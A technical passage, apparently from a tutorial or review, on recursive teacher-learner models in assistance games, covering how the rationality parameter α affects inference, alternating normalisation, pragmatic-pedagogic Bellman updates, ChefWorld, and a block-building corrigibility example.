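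Expected utility can fall while G rises, because the teacher's step may lower accuracy to raise entropy. Suppose the example has a second lawn instead of the pavement. One of the two lawns is harmful, each with probability 1/2, and the person crosses the safe one 90% of the time. L0 is 90% sure that the lawn the person crossed is safe. With α = 0.5, T1 chooses the safe and harmful lawns in the ratio √0.9 to √0.1, or 3 to 1, so it crosses the safe one only 75% of the time. L1 allows for this and is 75% sure.

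| Pair | Teacher's entropy | Expected utility (average log probability of the truth) | G at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 and L0 | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0.163 |
| T1 and L0 | 0.562 | −0.655 | 0.235 |
| T1 and L1 | 0.562 | −0.562 | 0.281 |

The learner's step recovers only some of the accuracy that the teacher's step gave up. With this result, Zaslavsky and colleagues disproved the conjecture that expected utility always improves with depth. The conjecture was based on earlier simulations, including those in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018). Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that nobody had noticed the exception because simulations usually start from a teacher whose entropy is already high, which leaves little entropy to gain. The pavement example also starts this way, because T0 tosses a coin on fine grass.

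*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes the speech-act recursion as an anytime algorithm, meaning one that can stop at any level and still return an answer. With two lawns and α = 0.5, the answers get worse with more computation, although people usually expect an anytime algorithm's answers to improve.

### The log-odds rule and the critical value of α

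The two-lawn example has a simple rule for any number of levels. If L gives probability p to the correct reading of a walk, the next teacher gives the right signal with probability p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α). By symmetry, the next learner's confidence is the same number. So one level changes the odds from p/(1 − p) to

(p / (1 − p))^α

Each level multiplies the log-odds by α. At α = 0.5, 90% certainty falls to 75%, then 63%, then 57%, and approaches 50%, where the walk conveys no information. At α = 2, it rises to 98.8% after one level and 99.98% after two. At α = 1, it stays at 90% however many levels the builder computes.

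The rule also covers the deceiver, whose soft policy uses L(r | d)^(−α). Each level then multiplies the log-odds by −α, which flips their sign. The swings die away, and the players converge to the coin-tossing fixed point, if and only if α is below 1.

Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is the dividing line more generally. Take K equally likely rewards, K demonstrations, no costs and no demonstration that completely rules out a reward. When the learner uses Bayes' rule, G becomes

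G = H(d) + (α − 1) I − α log K

H(d) measures how evenly the teacher uses the demonstrations overall, and the mutual information I measures how much the learner can infer about the reward from a demonstration. When α is below 1, information lowers G, and G is highest for a teacher who picks demonstrations at random. When α is above 1, information raises G, and G is highest for a teacher who has a separate demonstration for each reward. When α is exactly 1, the information term disappears.

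These statements concern the highest value of G, but alternating maximisation can stop at a lower one. There are also K! ways to pair rewards with demonstrations, all equally good by this measure, and the starting point determines which one the recursion approaches.

An α below 1 weakens the signal at every level here, so adding levels makes the learner less informed. Builders sometimes add levels to compensate for a low α, which they treat as a cautious setting.

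### The pavement example over many levels

The pavement example behaves differently because it contains a zero. L0 gives "harmful" zero probability after a walk on the grass, and raising zero to a power leaves it at zero. Only the pavement is ambiguous. Let ε be the probability that the learner gives "fine" after seeing pavement. When the grass is fine, the next teacher weighs the pavement at ε^α and the grass at 1:

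T(pavement | fine) = ε^α / (1 + ε^α)

When the grass is harmful, the teacher always takes the pavement. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the next learner's probability:

next ε = T(pavement | fine) / (T(pavement | fine) + 1) = ε^α / (1 + 2ε^α)

The rule is easier to follow in terms of the reciprocal, x = 1/ε. Each step replaces x with x^α + 2. At L0, ε = 1/3, so x starts at 3.

| α | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Limit | First level below 1% |
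|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.251 | 0.25 | Never |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.111 | 0 | L49 |
| 1.17 | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0 | L6 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.00007 | 0 | L2 |

At α = 1, x grows by 2 at each level, so ε is 1/(2k + 3) at level k (1/5, 1/7, 1/9). At α = 2, x is roughly squared at each level (3, 11, 123, 15,131), so the number of zeros after the decimal point in ε about doubles. At α = 0.5, x approaches 4, because √4 + 2 = 4, and each level removes about three quarters of the remaining gap. At that limit, the teacher still takes the pavement one time in three when the grass is fine, so the signal remains unclear, although the zero keeps it from fading away as the signal with two lawns did.

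Small differences in α matter far more over many levels than over one. The L1 learners differ by only about two percentage points between α = 1 and α = 1.17, the two values from speech-act studies mentioned earlier. But it takes 49 levels to bring ε below 1% with α = 1, compared with six with α = 1.17.

The slow approach at α = 1 can also trigger a stopping rule too early. A program that stops when no probability changes by more than 0.001 will halt at level 22 and report that ε has converged to 0.021, although the true limit is zero. With a stricter tolerance, the program will stop later, but ε will still be above zero. Plotting 1/ε against the level is safer, since a straight line that keeps rising shows that ε is approaching zero.

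This limit does not depend on the starting point. At α = 1, the truth-table learner starts at 1/2 and passes through 1/4 and 1/6, as Yang and colleagues calculated for the same table of ones and zeros. At α = 0.5, a learner that starts at ε = 0.1 rises to 0.25.

The limit depends on the prior. If the learner starts with probability b on "harmful" and b is below 1/2, the α = 1 recursion settles at a belief of 2b in "harmful" after the learner sees pavement, rather than at certainty. With b = 0.3, L0 gives "harmful" 46% and the learner at the limit gives it 60%. This happens because the α = 1 recursion pushes the teacher towards using every demonstration equally often overall. When harmful grass is less likely than fine grass, the teacher can only do that by sometimes taking the pavement when the grass is fine.

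For L0, pavement makes "harmful" the likelier reading only if the prior on "harmful" is above 1/3. Infinitely many levels at α = 1 lower this threshold only to 1/4. A larger α helps, but even α = 2 stalls when b is below about 0.17. With b = 0.1, for example, the belief in "harmful" after pavement settles at 23%. A best-responding teacher walks on fine grass whatever the prior, so L1 becomes certain in one round. A builder who tests a soft recursion only with equal priors may therefore conclude that it overcomes the inference ceiling, when it does so only for some priors.

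### A first teacher who makes mistakes

The exponential form of T0 contains no zeros, because a demonstrator with a finite rationality parameter sometimes walks on harmful grass. A version of the log-odds rule still applies. For the two rewards and two demonstrations, define

Λ = log [L(harmful | pavement) × L(fine | grass)] − log [L(fine | pavement) × L(harmful | grass)]

Λ is the logarithm of a cross-ratio. Scaling a row or column of the table multiplies both products by the same factor, so Λ does not change. Priors and costs that depend only on the demonstration cancel in the same way. Only the power α changes Λ, and each level multiplies Λ by α. With a perfect T0, Λ is infinite, so a low α could not reduce it to zero.

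For the earlier noisy T0 (a penalty of 2 and β = 1), whose L0 is 64% sure of harm after seeing pavement, Λ is 2. At α = 1, Λ stays at 2, and with equal priors the recursion splits it evenly between the two signals, so each has a log-odds of 1. The learner converges to being 73% sure of harm after pavement and 73% sure of "fine" after grass, and two levels bring it within half a percentage point of both values. More depth at α = 1 will not make the learner more certain than this, although the same recursion with a perfect T0 leads to certainty.

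Even rare mistakes have a noticeable effect. If T0 walks on harmful grass 1% of the time, the α = 1 limit still gives "fine" a probability of 9% after a walk on the pavement. This probability is roughly the square root of T0's error rate, so getting it down to 1% requires an error rate of about one in ten thousand.

In this calculation the penalty for harmful grass matters only to T0, and later teachers care only about accuracy. If every teacher also counts the penalty c, each level adds to Λ before multiplying it:

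next Λ = α (Λ + c)

With c = 2 and α = 0.5, Λ stays at 2 instead of halving at each level. At α = 1 it grows by 2 per level, and the learner approaches certainty. Zaslavsky and colleagues likewise note that a cost depending on both the meaning and the utterance can bring the critical α below 1. Keeping the task reward in the teacher's payoff at every level is therefore a simple safeguard against the recursion losing the information it started with.

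### Alternating normalisation at α = 1

The alternating-maximisation result does not establish whether the policies themselves converge. When α = 1, priors are equal and there are no costs, the recursion only repeats the scaling of columns and rows that produced T0 and L0. Yang and colleagues proved that this scaling converges for square tables that allow at least one complete pairing, meaning that each reward can be matched with its own fitting demonstration. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2019) extended this result to every finite table of non-negative numbers without empty rows or columns.

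Before running the recursion, a builder should delete any demonstration that fits no reward and handle any reward that has no fitting demonstration. The number of demonstrations can differ from the number of rewards. The limit of the recursion is a fixed point.

The proof by Yang and colleagues shows why the recursion doesn't cycle. They pick one complete pairing and multiply its entries. Scaling never lowers the product, which cannot exceed 1. In the pavement example, the only complete pairing matches the pavement with "harmful" and the grass with "fine". Its product is 1/2 for T0, 2/3 for L0, 3/4 for T1, 4/5 for L1, and so on towards 1.

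The remaining positive entry, for taking the pavement on fine grass, belongs to no complete pairing, because using it would leave "harmful" without a demonstration. Wang and colleagues showed that such entries fade to zero and slow the convergence, and that deleting them in advance does not change the limit. Once they are deleted, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each round. In the pavement example, deleting the entry gives the limit immediately and avoids the 49 levels.

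Yang and colleagues also proved when the limit of a square table is perfectly informative: exactly when the table allows one complete pairing and no more. A table with three rewards and three demonstrations, each of which fits two of the rewards, allows two:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstration 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

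Here T0 uses each fitting demonstration half the time, L0 splits its belief evenly, and later levels change nothing. The policies have therefore converged, but the learner gives the truth a probability of only 1/2. A better joint policy exists, since that probability would be 1 if both players adopted the same pairing. Raising α does not help, because equal entries stay equal under any power.

Wang and colleagues also showed that the limit changes continuously with the table, so a small enough error in the table causes only a small error in the limit. But the error in the table may have to be very small. In the previous example, replacing a zero entry with 0.01 moved the limit by 0.09 because of the square root.

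To get a sharper signal than α = 1 provides, a builder can raise each entry in the table to a power once, before the first scaling, and then normalise at α = 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) analyse this variant in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* and extend the scaling to unequal priors. In the pavement example with Λ = 2, squaring the entries once doubles Λ to 4, and the learner ends 88% sure of harm after seeing pavement. Applying α = 2 at every level would keep doubling Λ and drive the learner to certainty. The single power also magnifies any difference between the two players' starting tables, and if it is high enough, the players can settle on opposite pairings.

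## Extending the recursion to tasks that unfold over time

The simplest way to handle a longer task is to treat a whole path as one demonstration, as Ho and colleagues do. The earlier formulas then apply unchanged, but the list of possible demonstrations soon becomes too long. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 paths of four steps and more than a trillion of twenty. The robot also has to watch until the end without acting. If the person and the robot take turns instead, the person can see from the robot's behaviour what it has concluded so far, and can correct it.

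In a task with turns, each of the person's actions earns reward and also changes what the robot believes. If the grass is fine to walk on, walking on it is worth more when the robot watching doubts this than when it already knows. The person's best action therefore depends on the robot's belief, so the state must include that belief as well as everyone's position.

A step onto the pavement always puts the person on the pavement, but how far it shifts the robot's belief depends on what the person would have done if the reward had been different. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the shift therefore depends on the person's whole policy. That policy depends in turn on the value of each belief, which the planner is trying to calculate.

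### A planning problem with the belief as its state

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game can be turned into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know the reward. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "grass if fine, pavement if harmful". The person applies the rule in private. The coordinator sees the resulting action and, because it knows the rule, can use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about the reward.

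The hidden state consists of the state of the world and the true reward, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. In a general team problem, where both players keep receiving private information, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations. Here the only private information is the reward, which the person learns at the start, so there is a best pair of policies that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief.

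The drawback is the large number of rules. Each rule specifies an action for every possible reward, so the pavement example has four rules, while a task with five human actions and ten rewards has almost ten million. The coordinator also hands out the rules before the person learns the reward, so the players have in effect agreed on them in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players this way is infeasible in practice, but suggest that the solutions might help train people to teach.

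When all the teaching comes before the robot acts, the robot's best policy is simply to maximise the average reward under its belief. In the shortcut version of the pavement example, where crossing is worth 1 on fine grass and −2 on harmful grass, this gives the 2/3 threshold used earlier.

### What teaching does to feature counts

The paperclip example showed that when a learner assumes its teacher is behaving as an expert, the teacher's best response may not be expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on paths across a grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward of each square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 known points, each with an unknown weight between −1 and 1. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to fit the weights to the feature counts it had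 seen.

The expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

reward(path) − η × ‖expected counts − counts(path)‖²

where "expected counts" are the counts that the robot's model predicts under the true reward, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match them. In one illustrated case with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, and the robot learned little about anything else. The instructive demonstrator visited both.

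Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both demonstrators on 500 random rewards. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the paths that the two rewards predict (F above 962 and p below 0.0001 for each). Its advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10.

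In the pavement example, suppose the only feature is the number of walks on the grass, and its weight w can take any value instead of just two. The robot's model has the person walk on the grass with probability exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)). If the grass is fine, the true w is 0, and over two demonstrations the model predicts one walk on the grass on average. T0 picks a route at random each time, so half the time it takes the same route twice. To match those counts, the robot would need an infinitely large weight, positive or negative. The instructive demonstrator takes each route once, so the robot infers a weight of exactly 0.

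These counts no longer show what the person would ordinarily do, because the demonstrator has fitted them to one particular learner. A builder who uses the same paths to estimate how often people cross the grass will get a distorted figure. The fit also depends on how rational the robot assumes the person is, and the robot lost least when this rationality parameter was intermediate. If the parameter is too low, the robot learns nothing from any path. If it is too high, many rewards have the same best path, and the demonstrator cannot show the robot which one is true.

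This experiment had no human participants, but Ho and colleagues found a similar benefit with human demonstrators. They ran a standard IRL algorithm on the paths people took across the coloured tiles, and it recovered the rewards better from people showing the task than from people only doing it.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic Bellman equation

In the navigation experiment, the person taught a literal learner. Fisac and colleagues looked for a solution in which the robot also knows that the person is teaching. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over time, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to.

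Write s for the state of the world, b for the robot's belief, d for the person's action and a for the robot's action. Q(s, b, d, a; r) is the total reward the team can expect if the true reward is r and they take these actions now. The person chooses softly:

T(d | s, b, a; r) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, d, a; r))

The robot treats this policy as the likelihood in its belief update:

b′(r) ∝ T(d | s, b, a; r) b(r)

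The robot doesn't know r, so it chooses the action a that maximises the average of Q over its belief and over the person's likely replies:

Σ b(r) T(d | s, b, a; r) Q(s, b, d, a; r), summed over r and d

Because Q includes later steps, this choice also takes account of how much the person's reply will reveal. The last equation links one step to the next:

Q(s, b, d, a; r) = R(s, d, a; r) + γ E[Q′(s′, b′, d′, a′; r)]

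Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and primes mark the next step. The robot picks a′ by the rule above, and the person then picks d′ at random, with better options more likely.

A program solves these equations backwards. At the last step there is no future, so Q is just the immediate reward and the person has nothing to gain from teaching. One step earlier, the program has already computed the value of every possible belief at the end, but the belief an action will produce depends on T, which depends on Q, which depends on that belief. The program replaces the infinite hierarchy at each step with a fixed point, where the policy and the belief update agree with each other. It finds this fixed point for every state, belief and robot action before moving back another step.

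The pavement example shows how time changes the meaning of an action. In the shortcut version, the person demonstrates once, with β = 1, and the robot then walks n times. Stepping on harmful grass carries a loss of 2. Suppose the robot crosses the grass only if it saw the person do so. Demonstrating on the grass is then worth n more than taking the pavement if the grass is fine, and 2 + 2n less if it is harmful. With equal priors, the robot's resulting beliefs justify its policy, so the two policies form a fixed point.

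| Robot walks still to come | Person uses the grass when it is fine | Robot's belief in "fine" after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The first row is the noisy literal teacher described earlier. When more walks remain, the person has more reason to show that the grass is fine, so a walk on the pavement is stronger evidence that it isn't. A learner that uses one fixed likelihood for the whole task will therefore underrate early signals or overrate late ones.

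The backward solution may not be unique. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a red and a blue button whose meanings could be swapped. The pavement example also has two fixed points when n = 1 and the prior on "fine" is only 20%. In one, the robot crosses after seeing the person on the grass, and in the other it never crosses. The fixed point the program picks at a late step changes the values at every earlier step.

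Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any errors as part of the noise in the person's choices. This noise makes good actions less likely, but the choices still centre on the right ones, so it doesn't describe someone who consistently thinks the robot has understood when it hasn't. In the model, the person also sees the robot's move before choosing, which Fisac and colleagues justify by saying that people can usually predict a robot's action from its beginning.

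### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tried the equations on ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together, but only the person knows which meal to make. Both can slice bread and chop vegetables, but only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. Soup needs toasted bread, puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs toasted bread, chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. The team earns a reward only for the right meal.

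In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the goal is salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting is only weak evidence against salad, and the robot never works out that the goal is soup. A pragmatic robot expects the person to allow for its uncertainty. Someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach, which advances the meal and confirms the goal, so the robot concludes from the same action that the person wants soup.

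Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the team succeeds with four recipes when the robot starts with no preference among them.

| Person's rationality | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching barely helps at β = 1 because the person's choices are so noisy, but it more than doubles the success rate at β = 5. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium does about as well as standard IRL with a perfectly rational person. These are best cases because the simulated person follows the equilibrium exactly and the robot has the right value of β. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it can't separate the benefit of the person's teaching from that of the robot's interpretation.

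### A cheaper update

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the person's rules. Their method works with plans for the robot. A plan gives the robot's action now and says how it will respond to anything the person might do. For a given plan, the person knows the reward and can work out what each action will lead to. The program can therefore find the person's best action separately for each reward:

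V(plan; s, r) = R(s; r) + γ max over d of Σ P(s′ | s, d, a) V(plan after d; s′, r)

The sum runs over possible next states s′. If the person chooses softly, an average over actions, weighted by their probabilities, replaces the maximum. Any model of the person works if the choice depends on these values, so the choice rule with β is only one option.

The plan already fixes the robot's responses, so the program can compute this formula without working out what the robot will believe when it responds. The program uses a belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value under the robot's starting belief. This removes the circularity in the equations of Fisac and colleagues.

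The method can also find solutions that the level-by-level recursion misses. This happens in the version of the pavement example where the penalty for crossing harmful grass is only 0.4, for the person as well as the robot. The person walks first and chooses the best reply to the robot's plan.

| Robot's plan | Value if grass is fine | Value if grass is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
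| Always cross | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cross only after seeing the person on the grass | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross only after seeing the person on the pavement | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The recursion that started from T0 stopped at "always cross", but comparing plans finds the one worth 0.5. Once the robot follows that plan, the person gains a full point by walking on fine grass, so there is no tie that the person has to break in the right direction. Malik and colleagues proved that this method finds an optimal policy in any assistance game with a perfectly rational person. But the person has to know the robot's plan, which a new user won't.

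Their update cuts the time and memory for one step of exact planning by a factor equal to the number of human rules. In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The remaining difficulty is the number of robot plans. If the person and the robot each have two routes, the robot has 4 plans for one round, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four, before the program discards those that are never best. The number of plans also grows exponentially with the number of possible human actions, because a plan needs a response to each one. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that both exact methods scaled much worse with extra ingredients than with extra recipes.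 They handled larger tasks by sampling possible futures. With six or seven ingredients, their version was the only one of three sampling methods to solve the task within 30,000 samples.

Newer results suggest that the general problem has no exact shortcut. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied repeated games in which each round has one human action and one reply. An efficient algorithm can approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best joint policy's reward. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider false. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still call planning over beliefs intractable while a robot is running, and instead use games that one round of best responses can solve. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled to more than 10^400 possible goals by training against a fixed model of the person.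 This removes the circularity because the meaning of each action no longer depends on the robot.

In the solutions that Malik and colleagues found, waiting is also a signal, but it means something different than in ChefWorld. Their person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). After the robot has prepared the meat, a person who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Adding bread would have been useful, but it fits both recipes and is more likely to confuse the robot. Waiting means a sandwich here because making tomatoes indicates soup, whereas in ChefWorld it meant soup because salad had an action that gave it away. A designer therefore can't assume that waiting will mean the same thing in another task.

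Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person worked with a robot built for the equilibrium and a literal robot, on tasks with two to five recipes and two steps. Participants knew which robot was designed to expect teaching. Across all tasks, the equilibrium robot did only slightly better (p = 0.08), but its advantage was clear with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, so they may not have been tracking what each robot believed. In separate simulations, the person's behaviour affected success more than the robot's model of the person did.

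### Solving the fixed point afresh after each demonstration

If the person only wants to teach and the robot doesn't act between demonstrations, a method that needs much less computation is available. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020), the teacher sends one demonstration at a time and solves a new fixed point before each, and neither player plans beyond the current round. Both players start with a table, containing no zeros, of how well each demonstration fits each reward. Before every round, they rescale this table by the alternating normalisation described earlier, until each row sums to one and the column sums are proportional to the learner's current belief. The teacher then picks a demonstration at random, with probability proportional to its entry in the true reward's column, and the row for that demonstration becomes the learner's new belief.

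The pavement example can use the table for the noisy teacher from earlier, with a penalty of 2 and β = 1. The ordinary learner below is L0, which uses that teacher's probabilities throughout.

| Walks seen, in order | Ordinary learner's belief in "harmful" | Sequential cooperative learner's belief in "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 64% | 73% |
| Pavement, pavement | 76% | 90% |
| Pavement, grass | 30% | 56% |
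| Grass, pavement | 30% | 44% |

For the cooperative learner, the order of the walks matters because the players reinterpret each walk in light of the current belief. The teacher adapts too. If the grass is fine to walk on, the teacher's first walk is on the grass 73% of the time. After a misleading first walk on the pavement, the chance that the teacher walks on the grass next is 82%.

The same adaptation has an odd result when the grass is harmful. The teacher takes the pavement 73% of the time at first, but only 62% after the learner has seen it once. As the learner approaches certainty, the share falls towards 50%, because the normalisation pushes the teacher towards using every demonstration equally often. A real person would not walk on harmful grass half the time just because the learner had already understood. The method scores demonstrations only on accuracy, with no penalty for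 performing them, so it suits examples on a screen better than physical actions.

Wang and colleagues proved that the cooperative method is consistent: if the learner's starting belief doesn't rule out the true reward, the belief converges to it in probability. They also derived how fast it converges. In the pavement example with harmful grass, the log-odds of the truth grow in the long run by about 0.43 per walk with the cooperative method, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary learner. With fine grass, the rate is 0.43 for both. In simulations with random tables, the cooperative method was faster on average at every size they tried. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all 100 million samples.

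The method is more sensitive to errors about the learner's belief. An ordinary learner reaches the truth from any starting belief that allows it, because the teacher ignores that belief. A cooperative teacher tracks it, and a teacher who starts with the wrong estimate keeps choosing demonstrations to suit a belief the learner doesn't hold. The learner can then become certain of the wrong reward, and more demonstrations won't fix this. In simulations with three or four hypotheses, the success rate fell roughly in proportion to the error. Wang and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an error of size ε leaves a success rate above 1 − ε/p, where p is the probability that the teacher thinks the learner initially gives the truth. If they are right, an error of 0.02 with p = 0.1 could cause failure up to 20% of the time, and the risk is greatest when the learner initially considers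 the truth unlikely.

They also compared the two methods in a small grid world where a teacher moves towards one of two goals. The cooperative learner identified the goal from fewer moves. But when the teacher's and learner's discount factors differed by 0.1, the teacher's estimate of the learner's belief was less accurate than with ordinary Bayesian inference.

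## Deciding how many levels to compute

Each level requires more computation and adds an assumption about the person. Suppose for now that the assumptions hold, so that a robot built as L1 meets T1 and one built as L2 meets T2. Even then, many levels change the robot's beliefs but not its actions.

### How much one action can tell a literal learner

L0's belief that the grass is harmful cannot exceed 2/3 after one walk on the pavement. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the general form of this ceiling. Write n(r) for the number of best actions under reward r. A perfectly rational T0 picks each of them with probability 1/n(r), so after seeing action d,

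L0(r | d) = [P(r) / n(r)] / Σ [P(r′) / n(r′)]

The sum runs over every reward r′ for which d is a best action. If more than one reward qualifies, L0 cannot become certain of any of them. For example, if three equally likely rewards have one, two and four best actions, all including d, L0's belief in the first reward rises to only 57%.

Suppose there are two possible rewards. The true one has k best actions, and the other has the same k plus some more, for a total of m. If the robot starts with probability b on the true reward, the ceiling on that belief is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). In the pavement example, k = 1 and m = 2 when the grass is harmful, which gives the earlier 2b/(1 + b). The belief can pass one half only if b is above k/(k + m), which is 1/3 here. If the two rewards have the same best actions, the belief doesn't change.

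This ceiling applies to a single action. If T0 picks a route afresh each time, the belief of a robot that starts at b = 0.2 rises to 33% after it sees one walk on the pavement, 50% after two and 67% after three. So if the person can demonstrate several times before the robot has to act, a few more demonstrations may raise the robot's belief as much as an extra level would.

### The block-building game

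More demonstrations don't help when the robot must act at once. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, one squat and one tall, and only the person knows which. The robot learns nothing from the person's first block, because placing it is the only sensible move for either shape. The robot puts a second block on top, which also suits both. Each player then has one block left. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. A correct placement earns the team 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

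| Person's block | Robot's block | Points if the person wants squat | Points if the person wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

If the L0 robot starts with a belief of b = 0.2 in the squat shape, the person has no move that leads to that shape. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in squat rises only to 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places a block on top, the robot becomes certain of tall and puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The same happens for any b below 1/3.

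One round of mutual modelling fixes this.

| Policy | Squat wanted, or person places at the side | Tall wanted, or person places on top |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Side | Side or top, 1/2 each |
| L0 | Believes squat 1/3, places on top | Certain of tall, places at the side |
| T1 | Side | Top |
| L1 | Certain of squat, places at the side | Certain of tall, places at the side |

T1 and L1 earn 2 points whichever shape the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the L1 robot corrigible because the person can steer it to either shape from any starting belief.

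But L1 places its block at the side in both cases. A robot that ignored the person and always did this would earn the same 2 points with T1, because the person's block determines the shape. The example shows that L0 can take control of the outcome away from the person, but it's weak evidence that a robot needs to infer the goal to give control back. The baselines should include a fixed policy like this one.

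When b is above 1/3, L0 also places its block at the side after either move. L1 is more certain than L0, but the two robots behave identically.

### Why the modelled robot has to make mistakes

T1's policy in the table depends on how T1 expects L0 to choose actions. If b = 0.2 and T1 expects L0 to take its best action every time, the tall shape results whatever the person does, so both moves are worth 0 if the person wants squat and 2 if the person wants tall. If T1 breaks these ties at random, its moves carry no information and L1 learns less than L0 did.

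The slightly noisy L0 introduced earlier removes the tie. Call its rationality parameter β_R. At β_R = 1, L0 places a block at the side 34% of the time after the person has done so. It places one on top 12% of the time after the person has placed one there. These mistakes give the person's moves different values:

| Person's block | Value if the person wants squat | Value if the person wants tall |
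|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

L0 is less certain after a side block than after a top block, so it makes more mistakes there. Those mistakes help a person who wants squat and hurt one who wants tall, so T1 now prefers the side block for squat and the top block for tall. The noise exists only in the model. The robot that the builder deploys, L1, always takes its best action.

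A person with a finite rationality parameter β_H needs a difference large enough to notice. Write x for the chance that L0 places at the side after a side block, and y for the chance that it places on top after a top block. When b is below 1/3,

x = 1 / (1 + exp(κβ_R)), with κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b)

y = 1 / (1 + exp(2β_R))

A person who wants tall gains 2(x − y) by placing a block on top. Because κ is always below 2, x is larger than y and the gain is positive. But as β_R grows, the gain shrinks in proportion to exp(−κβ_R), so β_H has to grow faster than exp(κβ_R) for the signal to stay clear. Making the modelled robot very noisy doesn't help either. It then replies almost at random whatever it sees, and β_H has to grow faster than 1/β_R. With b = 0.2, the formulas give these requirements:

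| Modelled robot's β_R | Gain from placing on top when the person wants tall | β_H at which L1 is 50% sure of squat after a side block | β_H at which L1 is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 17 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 20 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 545 | 1,410 |

A β_R near 1 is close to the best choice here, and most of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's plots use that value. But even if the builder picks the most favourable β_R, an extreme prior of b = 0.01 requires the person's β_H to exceed about 250 before a side block makes squat the more likely reading. L1 is therefore corrigible from any starting belief if the person is perfectly rational, but a noisy person can fail to change the belief of a robot that starts out nearly certain. When b is 1/3 or more, the exponential requirement no longer applies.

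### When one round is enough

A game passes the earlier test for whether one round is enough if each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't stop the team from earning its full-information value (what it would earn if the robot already knew the goal). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" for a given state and prior if it passes this test.

They prove that in such a game, T1 and L1 form an optimal equilibrium in the limit of perfect rationality. The result also covers tasks with many steps. The method values an action by assuming that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. This assumption is normally too optimistic, but it is correct here because each signal identifies one goal.

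The algorithm checks both conditions and builds the policies at the same time:

1. For each goal, find T0's best actions. For each human action, compute L0's belief.
2. Compute how often a slightly noisy L0 would make each reply.
3. Use these replies to value every human action under every goal, and list the best actions for each goal.
4. Stop and report failure if an action appears on two lists, or if a listed action puts the full-information value out of reach.
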